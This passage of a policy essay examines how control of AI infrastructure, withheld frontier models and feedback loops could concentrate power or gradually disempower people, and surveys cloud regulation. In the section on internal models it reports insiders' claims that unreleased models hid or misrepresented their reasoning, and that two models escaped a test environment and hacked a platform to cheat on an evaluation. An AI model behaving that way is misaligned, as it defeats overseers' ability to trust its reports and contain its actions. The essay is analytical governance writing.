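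The government also still wanted Anthropic's best technology. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it. Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, which may have strengthened its position more than its existing contracts did.

### Models that stay inside the company

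In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its skill at hacking. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Mythos could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure important software first. OpenAI later released its Astra model broadly but at first limited its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the plan).

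Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in a widely used operating system, and the system's maker can fix 100 a week. If the model's developer releases it to everyone at once, attackers will still be able to exploit 900 flaws after the first week. If the maker gets ten weeks' private access first, it can fix them all before attackers get the model, which benefits the public. But a small software company without early access will still have its flaws on the day of release, so whoever chooses who gets early access also decides whose software is protected first.

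The US government had become involved in deciding who gets access to AI, and in June investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) concluded that access was becoming too valuable for officials to make these decisions opaquely. A government that can influence who gets access could also reward friendly companies, though the article doesn't show that this happened.

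Developers also use unreleased models themselves. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company called it one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. Model 2 was a noticeable improvement, but a smaller one than Mythos had been. Keeping an experimental version in-house is normal in most industries and isn't evidence of hoarding.

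By November the gap between internal and released models seemed larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

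The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't test models they can't access. But in the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that the stronger models exist. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Withholding a model keeps it away from criminals, but it doesn't stop the model from causing harm itself, or an executive from misusing it. It also leaves fewer outsiders able to notice such harm or misuse.

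A developer can also widen the gap in capability between itself and its customers by withholding models. If it used to release each model two months after its own staff started using it and now waits a year, customers fall ten months further behind, even though their existing products are no worse. Meanwhile, the developer can use the better model to write software, find weaknesses in other people's systems or build its successor. If the model speeds up the developer's research, the gap will keep growing. Mills describes a proposal to offer outsiders the model's benefits through products for science, mathematics or business, without giving them the full model. That would spread some of the gains, but the developer would choose which problems its customers could work on.

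Competition limits how long a company can withhold a model. When OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for part of 2019, the engineer Chip Huyen thought the staged release was of little use because others could easily copy the work, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Copying today's frontier models takes far more computing power, so withholding them has more effect. But Anthropic and OpenAI both lose revenue on models they don't sell, and either could win customers by releasing first.

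Competition from open-weight models also limits this leverage. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from such scrutiny. The warnings may well be sincere and correct, since nobody can withdraw an open model after release if it turns out to be good at hacking. But if governments restricted open models while the leading companies kept their best models private, almost everyone else would have to ask those companies for access.

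Some politicians want to know more before that happens. After Mills's report, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act. For now, outsiders learn about the strongest models mainly from what the companies choose to publish and what their staff leak.

### When the cloud fails by accident

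On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted thousands of services around the world, including Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and several British banks. Two automated processes had clashed while updating the internet address of a database, which left the address blank. Other systems that relied on the database then failed. Amazon restored the database in about three hours, but full recovery took about 15 hours.

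The outage gave nobody power over the banks. Amazon made no demands and had every reason to repair the fault quickly, whereas a supplier that cuts off a customer on purpose can continue until the customer gives in. An outage shows who depends on a hub, sometimes including people who didn't know they did. It is weaker evidence of who would give in to a threat, because a bank that can't function during a 15-hour outage may still be able to change suppliers in a month.

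Backups that protect against accidents may not help if the provider deliberately cuts off service. A bank that runs its systems in Amazon's data centres in Virginia can probably survive a fault there if it keeps a second copy in Amazon's data centres in Ohio. If Amazon closed the bank's account, by choice or on the US government's orders, the bank would lose access to both copies at once.

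## Ways to disperse or check control of infrastructure

A bank that keeps a working copy of its systems with a second cloud company is much less vulnerable if Amazon closes its account. Governments can make it cheaper to change suppliers, fund new ones, restrict what the owners of infrastructure may do, or require them to report what they are doing. Europe has done the most to lower the cost of switching. The most drastic restrictions are still proposals.

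### Cheaper exits from the cloud

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers. According to the European Commission's *Data Act explained*, a company that rents out basic computing must help departing customers get comparable results from the same type of service elsewhere. Companies that sell software through the cloud must let customers export their data in a common format. From 12 January 2027, no provider may charge for switching, including "egress fees" for taking data out. These rules will often cover AI sold as a cloud service, though it is unsettled whether they cover some services, according to NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026).

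The fees for taking data out may be a small part of the cost of moving to another provider. Suppose a hospital group stores 500,000 gigabytes with a provider that charges 5 cents per gigabyte to take data out, and rebuilding and testing the group's applications elsewhere would cost $2 million. Abolishing the fee would save $25,000, or about 1% of the total. It would not make the move faster, so if moving takes 90 days, a provider that threatened to cut the hospitals off would have nearly as much leverage as before.

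OVHcloud, a French provider that would gain from easier switching, argues in TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* that the ban does not remove technical obstacles such as proprietary data formats. Customers may also have to pay two providers during the move, or a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

A provider may still charge customers who use two clouds in parallel for the actual cost of transferring data, according to Market Business News' *EU cloud switching fees end in January*. Yet keeping a live copy on a second cloud is the best protection against a cut-off. Free switching mainly helps customers who can plan to leave months ahead.

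Lawmakers are already revising the Data Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the proposed changes would exempt many custom-made services under older contracts from the switching duties, though not from the ban on fees. Member states agreed their position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, notes that neither the Commission nor the Council has settled whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early. This question may matter more than egress fees to a ministry with several years left on its contract.

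### Britain and the EU investigate Amazon and Microsoft

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a similar aim but has relied on persuasion. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years. It also found that Microsoft could charge Amazon and Google more for some of its software than it charged some customers of its own cloud. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules on them.

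The CMA's board instead accepted voluntary steps in March 2026. Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, lower them for those who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) says the effect on customers' choices "remains to be seen". *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the decision started a debate about whether the regulator is doing enough.

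In its defence, the CMA got results quickly. A formal investigation takes up to nine months before the CMA can impose any rules, and by October the companies had removed the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres with Google's. The better test is whether more customers switch, since fewer than 1% a year did so before. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) reports that in November it began gathering evidence on two of the remaining technical obstacles: how clouds control who may log in to what, and Kubernetes, software for running applications across many machines.

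Microsoft made no material progress on its licensing, so the CMA opened a formal investigation of the company's business software, which about 20 million people in Britain use each month. In October the CMA proposed strategic market status for this software. Microsoft disputes the findings and says its products, including Copilot, work with competing services, according to The Indian Express's *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026)).

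The EU is closer to binding rules for the cloud itself. In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that restricts how the largest platforms treat customers and rivals. Neither service meets the law's size thresholds, but together they have 55% of the European market, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. In early December, unnamed sources told Reuters to expect a final decision within weeks. If the services are designated as gatekeepers, the companies would have six months to comply.

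The Commission also called the companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud (The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*). A year earlier, the CMA had concluded that AI played only a limited role in that choice. Customers' priorities may have changed since then. If the Commission is right, a strong position in AI now helps a company keep its cloud customers, and easier switching matters more than it did.

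How well the DMA will work is less certain. The investigations the Commission opened in November 2025 included a separate one into whether the law suits cloud services. Enforcement has also caused political problems. By October the DMA had led to fines of €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €890 million for Google. President Trump objects to the law, which has complicated trade talks, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*.

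### Public computing power

Switching rules do little for customers who have no better provider to switch to, so some governments are paying for alternatives. In January 2023 an American task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years to create a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power, data and models. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later with contributions from companies, including $30 million of technology from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft.

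California's AI safety law of September 2025, SB 53, provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud for research. That part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

These sums are far smaller than private spending. The task force's request comes to about $430 million a year, which OpenAI would spend in just over three days under its 2026 computing budget of about $50 billion.

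A public programme can still be useful without competing with OpenAI. If each chip costs $30,000, $430 million buys about 14,000 of Nvidia's H100s (ignoring buildings and electricity), enough to hold over a thousand copies of the open-weight model Kimi K2. Marciniak worries that universities without industrial-scale computing can't reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their best systems. He adds that cloud credits may steer researchers towards topics that suit the donor's platform. Governments could therefore afford to give researchers the computing power to check companies' claims independently, provided the companies also let them test their closed models.

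Europe's plans are larger. In April 2025 the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It wants €20 billion, partly from private investors, for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. All five would cost roughly two-thirds as much as one Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana. If each of their 500,000 chips equalled 2.5 H100s, they would provide 1.25 million H100 equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Europe could train good models with that much computing power, but it wouldn't catch up with the leaders.

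### Would a national champion disperse power?

A government that can't afford to fund many new suppliers can still reduce concentration by backing one. European governments subsidised Airbus for decades. Without Airbus, airlines that wanted a large jet would have had almost no alternative to Boeing after it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Similarly, a European cloud company outside American jurisdiction would have been useful to the International Criminal Court when its prosecutor lost his email account.

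The effect of backing a national champion depends on whether customers can refuse to use it. Suppose a country's public bodies buy 70% of their cloud services from one American company and 30% from another, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (a measure of market concentration) of 5,800. If a national company takes 30 percentage points from the larger supplier, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the index falls to 3,400. If the government instead orders every public body to use the national company, the index rises to 10,000. Foreign governments then lose their leverage, but the country's own ministers gain influence over the only supplier, which is worse for a citizen who mainly fears those ministers.

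In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) counts a system as infrastructure when others organise their work around it and can't replace it without serious disruption. A domestic supplier's system can meet that description as easily as a foreign one's. The paper is conceptual and contains no data, but the point applies to practical choices such as joint purchasing. Norway's draft budget for 2027 proposes 30 million kroner for more joint purchasing agreements, including for cloud services. NORDIA Law warns that being locked in to one provider costs more when buyers consolidate their purchases into fewer, larger agreements.

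A champion also does not change the lower parts of the supply chain. The gigafactories would probably still use American-designed chips from TSMC, so an American export ban or a blockade of Taiwan would stop their expansion.

### Separation, equal terms and merger control

The most drastic proposal is structural separation, which would stop a cloud company from also developing AI models or owning a stake in a developer. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) includes it among its remedies. One precedent dates from 1906, when Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway with its own coal mines could deny wagons to competing mines. Google has a similar conflict of interest because it rents chips to Anthropic while developing Gemini.

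Separation would remove that conflict, but it has drawbacks. Google designs its chips and models together, which probably makes both better. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised billions from cloud companies and would need other investors. A separated cloud company could still overcharge or cut off a hospital that can't move its records.

A milder rule would require cloud companies to serve rival developers on the same terms as their own. This would preserve the benefits of integration but be harder to enforce. When Google's cloud division supplies Google's model developers, the price is only an internal accounting entry, and during a shortage the delivery date may matter more than the price. In current law, the DMA's limits on companies favouring their own products come closest to such a rule, but they don't create a general duty to share scarce chips fairly.

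Suppliers would also need to be able to refuse dangerous customers. A strict duty to serve everyone might have stopped Microsoft from disabling the services used by the Israeli intelligence unit. But any exception gives a supplier an excuse to turn away a competitor, so someone independent would have to review refusals.

Merger control can stop a dominant company from buying another company in its supply chain. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm in 2022 after American regulators sued to block it. Arm licenses chip designs to many of Nvidia's competitors, which would have had to depend on a rival for them. Partnerships are harder to regulate this way. In 2024 and 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and decided that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules. Merger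 control also doesn't affect a company that grows by building its own data centres, as most of the largest owners have.

### Reporting on clusters and internal models

Regulators can only restrict the computing clusters and AI models they know about. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to meet the first threshold. Running at full theoretical speed, that cluster would reach the second threshold in under 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

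The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, and it is less clear how far it applies to models a company uses only internally.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has explicitly required large AI developers to report catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must send summaries of these risks to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so when staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told a reporter in November about internal models that were hard to control, the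 public had no official account to compare with theirs.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as mass deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A company that used a secret model to outmanoeuvre its competitors or a parliament might have nothing to report. Lawmakers who worry about power would have to ask for other facts, such as how far internal models are ahead of public ones, how much computing power goes to internal use, and who may give the models orders. An independent auditor could check these without publishing details that would help thieves or competitors.

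### Votes on data centres

Local residents have more direct control over data centre construction than most regulators do. On 3 November 2026, US voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

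These votes give towns power over land, but they probably do little to limit owners' power over AI. A company that loses one vote can build elsewhere, and Marciniak notes that the largest buyers of electricity can influence a region's grid planning while choosing among jurisdictions. If so many towns refused that sites became scarce everywhere, companies that already had data centres would face fewer new competitors, so the votes might increase concentration even as they slowed the growth of AI.

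Being able to refuse a data centre gives residents something to bargain with. Ohio now requires large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less, which protects households from paying for unused power lines. In Chile, an environmental court required a data-centre project in Santiago to take account of climate effects. Such conditions make owners bear more of the costs of their data centres. A state can set them for every site at once, which makes it harder for owners to play one town off against another. A town could also ask for computing time for its university, though that wouldn't let it influence which models run there.

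### Dispersal against containment

Spreading control of AI weakens its owners, but it can also give more people dangerous capabilities. The strongest argument for containment is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that chips are a promising place to apply controls because very few companies make them, and officials can count them, deny access to them and detect large clusters. A government that broke up the chip supply chain to reduce concentration would therefore lose some of its ability to stop a reckless developer.

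Suppose each organisation with a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of misusing it or letting criminals steal it. The chance of at least one incident in a year is then about 3% with three such organisations (1 − 0.99³) and about 63% with 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The best argument for dispersal is that more defenders would also have the model. If they used it to stop 99% of these incidents, the risk with 100 holders would fall to about 1%, lower than with three holders and no such defence. Defence that effective is plausible for software flaws, which defenders can find and fix, but much less so for a new virus, because vaccines take longer to make and distribute than software patches. The calculation also leaves out how the three holders might use their advantage. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting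 powerful models to a few companies and governments would itself create a dangerous imbalance of power.

Licensing could make that imbalance permanent. If the tests and paperwork for a licence to train large models cost $20 million, they would take up 0.04% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 but a fifth of the funds of a start-up with $100 million. The government that issues licences can also favour its friends, and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests this is a realistic worry. Sastry and colleagues favour some compute controls but warn that badly designed ones could centralise power.

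One compromise applies strict rules only to the few largest developers, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. This protects small companies, but the threshold will miss dangerous models if they become cheap to train. Another holds back a new capability until defenders have prepared, then releases it widely. That works only if someone other than the developer sets the release date, since a developer profits from its lead. A third keeps the most dangerous systems in few places but requires several independent bodies to approve certain uses, much as Forethought suggests for autonomous weapons. This makes abuse harder without giving more people access to those systems.

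The conflict affects some measures more than others. A hospital that moves from Microsoft's cloud to OVHcloud gets no new ability to build a weapon, and a regulator that inspects an internal model doesn't give the model to anyone. Switching rights and reporting duties therefore add little risk, and governments can strengthen them without first settling the argument about open models. The hard choices are about the weights of the strongest models and the clusters large enough to train them. The right choice probably differs from one capability to another, and so far developers make most of these choices themselves.

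## How the three channels could reinforce one another

The companies that decide when to release the strongest models also run popular assistants and sell AI to governments. Google, for example, owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, puts its own summaries above links to other websites, and supplies AI to the Pentagon. A gain in one of these roles could lead to gains in the others.

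In the simplest loop, owners of infrastructure would use their control of the assistants people consult to weaken opposition to automation. Public agencies would then automate more of their work with the same companies' products, and the contracts would help pay for more data centres. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that, in such chains generally, evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole.

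### The evidence for each link

Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX all own large data centres and control a chatbot. But OpenAI reaches more than a billion people a week while renting most of its computing power, so a company can have this kind of influence without owning the hardware. It is conjecture that owners use this influence to protect their AI businesses. Grok is the clearest case of a chatbot that may reflect its owner's views, and the evidence there concerns subjects such as abortion rather than the owner's AI business. A cloud company could also press OpenAI or Anthropic to change their chatbots' answers, but both rent from several suppliers, which would make the demand easier to refuse.

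The link from attention to weaker opposition is also conjecture. Chatbots can shift people's views on policy by several points, and X's ranked feed has moved political opinions. Neither result shows that a company can make the public friendlier to its own data centres, and opposition is currently vocal. American voters rejected data centres in nearly all of last month's ballot measures. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, spoke out against a "handover" of society to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded on X, whose owner also controls an AI developer, by calling for a pause in advanced AI development. Opposition might have been stronger without the companies' influence, but nobody has shown that.

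Sahoo argues that this kind of influence is hard to notice, because if AI changes what people value, they may never feel the loss that would make them object. In this account, distorted culture then distorts politics, which leads to weaker regulation and faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. This could happen, but like the third dimension of power that Lukes described, it is hard to prove. Sahoo also says that social media algorithms have already shifted elections, but the experiments on X and Facebook don't come close to showing that.

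Companies can also influence regulation more directly by spending money on politics, which can affect a law without changing what the public thinks. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light rules for AI.

There is some evidence that public agencies depend on the same few suppliers. The Pentagon buys from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the Department of Transportation has used Google's Gemini to draft rules. But the schemes that did the most documented harm to citizens didn't rely on these companies; Robodebt, for example, used simple division.

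Dependence also gives governments some power over suppliers. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #166* (2026), Google's contract with the Pentagon permits all lawful uses and requires the company to change or remove safety barriers on request. He adds that the White House was in effect blocking Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos model from about 50 companies to about 120, partly because officials feared the government wouldn't get enough use of it.

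Even a policy meant to spread the gains from AI could deepen governments' dependence on cloud companies. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that models process. Cloud companies would count the tokens, check the developers' figures and report what each developer owed. A government that relied on this tax would need Amazon, Google and Microsoft to help collect it.

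Public contracts pay for some infrastructure, but so far they are small beside private spending. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI has budgeted about that much for every day and a half of computing in 2026. The Pentagon's main cloud contracts are larger, at up to $9 billion, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share that over more than five years. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business this year but still has one of the strongest publicly available models. Governments would matter more as customers if private investors pulled out.

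### When a loop runs away

Suppose a company gains 10 units of power, and one trip round the loop returns half of each gain. The company gains another 5 in the next round, then 2.5, then 1.25. The total approaches 20 and never passes it:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20

If the loop returns all of each gain, every round adds another 10 and the total grows without limit. If it returns more than that, each round adds more than the last.

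| Share of each gain returned | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (the gain provokes a backlash) | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 100 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 259.6 | No limit |

A loop can do a lot of harm even if each gain is smaller than the last. At a return of 0.9, where each gain is 90% of the one before, the company ends up with ten times its first gain. In practice, a loop with a return above 1 would eventually slow down, because nobody can win more than all of a market or all of the votes.

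A loop's return is the product of its links' returns. If three links each pass on 1.5 times what they receive, but the fourth passes on only a tenth, the loop's return is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.1, or about 0.34. One weak link is enough to stop the loop from running away. The political loop probably returns much less than 1 today, because one of its links is small and nobody has demonstrated another. This is a guess, since no one has measured the return for this loop or the others described here. The commercial loop that Marciniak describes, between computing power, better models and paying customers, does not depend on voters or ministries and is probably stronger.

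The closest thing to a measurement is an estimate for a different loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. In November 2026 the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the change. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) describes the estimate and notes that there is no evidence yet of a cycle that sustains itself without people. The doubled rate also doesn't show whether gains lead to further gains, because AI could double the speed of research once and then add nothing more.

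Regulators could collect better data. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, wants developers to report how much of this research loop they have automated. Governments could ask their own agencies similar questions about suppliers and spending.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The best-known argument that such loops could end badly comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

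1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
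5. A loss of influence in one system weakens people's influence in the others.
6. If the losses build on one another, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, possibly for good.

Tax shows how a state's need for its people could shrink. Irwin and his co-authors use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of the whole economy:

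maximum labour tax revenue = L ÷ (1 + εL)

L is workers' share of national income, and ε describes how the taxable labour base responds. If ε is 0.5 (an invented value) and workers receive 60% of income, the maximum is about 46% of the economy. If their share falls to 10%, the maximum falls below 10%. The government would then depend mainly on taxes from the owners of AI, and would have more reason to listen to them than to its citizens.

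Irwin and colleagues draw the same comparison with oil states as Hadshar, but they exaggerate when they write that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent much of their oil money on their citizens while giving them little say. This corrected account fits the theory better, since people could lose their influence over a state that still pays them well.

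Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people who notice this shift in power may be unable to stop it, because the tools for stopping it are under pressure too. Suppose workers ask parliament to protect their jobs. The companies replacing them have growing profits to spend on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and if they win, their profits grow again. This example of the fifth step depends on the link between attention and regulation, which is the link with the least evidence.

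The second step is also hard to test because every state so far has needed human workers and soldiers. Laws and shared values may matter more than the argument assumes.

### Drift and seizure

Unlike an AI-enabled coup, which someone has to plan and which puts a few people in power if it succeeds, gradual disempowerment needs no plan, and even the heads of AI companies might lose out. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a lecture by Dean Ball that OpenAI published as his personal view, describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and decide where to invest. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop managing it, because a competitor that has already done so will beat them. Ball leaves open whether a small group would end up with extraordinary power or everyone would lose power.

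The two dangers call for partly opposite defences. Having several rival AI companies makes it harder for one of them to take over a country, but competition also pushes each company to remove the people who slow it down. A single company under strict public control would face less of this pressure, but someone plotting to seize power would gain much more by capturing it. Keeping human officials who can refuse orders helps against both dangers.

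Drift could also make it easier to seize power, because a government that has replaced most of its soldiers and tax officials with AI to save money has fewer people left who could refuse to serve a usurper.

Some people may willingly give up control. Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report that executives were pushing back against the view, said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. He suspects the criticism came largely from OpenAI, a competitor, and notes that the alignment researcher Jan Leike rejects the idea. Mowshowitz himself complains that the companies have no workable plan for keeping people in charge of such systems.

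### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit's group describes only feedback that makes matters worse, with society sliding towards disaster and hardly anyone fighting back. In terms of the calculation, his objection means that the return could fall as power grows, and might turn negative.

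People can also react before the technology arrives. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take over could produce strikes, bans or riots that change what developers build. Jedlička calls such upheaval a "social singularity" when it is strong enough to redirect AI. He expects results to differ between places because, for example, the European Union has more social protection to absorb job losses, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over how companies deploy AI. A single worldwide slide into disempowerment therefore seems unlikely to him.

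The votes against data centres support Jedlička's argument, and so does one of his examples, the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. After 148 days the writers won limits on how studios could use AI. But they won because the studios needed scripts. He also cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and power looms still spread. If AI could write the scripts and police the streets, a future strike might fail as the Luddites' revolt did.

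Kulveit and his co-authors consider revolt but expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. Jedlička thinks they dismiss the possibility of revolt too easily, but he accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power and even fix a society's path permanently. He also warns against assuming that societies will escape this time because they have escaped before.

His critique is a convincing argument against a smooth and inevitable decline, but a weaker one against the underlying danger, because resistance works best while employers and governments still need the people who resist. Displaced professionals who organise early would have much more bargaining power than those who come after them.

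### Does slow change protect people?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think that people and organisations will set the pace. AI may find promising drugs quickly, for instance, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind invention. They also doubt that AI can do everything its test scores suggest. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

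If they are right, each round of a loop takes longer. Suppose the return is 1.1, so each round adds 10% more than the one before. The gain per round then doubles after a little over seven rounds. That takes about seven years if each round lasts one year, but about 29 if each lasts four because agencies have to rewrite rules, sign contracts and retrain staff. Voters and courts would have far more time to act, but the gain per round would still grow unless something also lowered the return to 1 or less.

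Organisations can move fast by skipping slow steps, as Australia's welfare department did with Robodebt when it stopped contacting employers. A new company of the kind Ball describes wouldn't have to reform an old workforce. Slowness also makes decisions harder to undo, as the Pentagon found when it tried to stop using Claude.

Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions and don't think slow institutions are enough protection. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from AI's harms, the most neglected defence. This fits reasonably well with the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who say little about speed. The two groups mainly disagree about whether institutions can keep their place as AI improves. Kapoor's group regards institutions as a source of stability, while Kulveit's group expects them to stop serving people once they no longer need people.

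### What would make a shift irreversible

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A country can therefore hand a great deal of work to AI without being permanently disempowered if its people keep the right to decide, can replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals, including new ones, and reliably achieve them. People can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A benefits minister who can't follow how the software handles each claim has lost some control, but parliament can still order a different system. If only the supplier can run the payments, however, a law requiring a different system may have no effect.

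Lost skills could be one reason for that. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models people who rely on AI and lose abilities they no longer use. In one simulation, human capability settled at about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the AI setting at 0.85, but fell to about 0.10 with it at 0.90. Over part of the range of settings, the outcome depends entirely on whether people start out dependent on AI, so going back to an earlier level of AI use wouldn't necessarily restore the skills. Frequent crises kept capability much higher, at about 0.60, presumably because they made people practise. The model is simplified, and its results don't show whether a real agency has a tipping point or where it would be.

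For a shift in power to last everywhere, several checks would have to fail. Elections could fail as a check without being cancelled. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical world around 2049 in which people still vote, but their representatives merely approve what AI systems recommend. There is no evidence that this will happen.

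Courts would fail if officials, or the machines that had replaced them, stopped carrying out rulings. Courts can also be too slow, as they were with Robodebt.

Competition between AI developers protects customers from depending on a single supplier, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that it does much less to protect citizens from the state. Competition would fail completely as a check if one developer pulled far ahead, or if all developers depended on a supplier that one government controlled.

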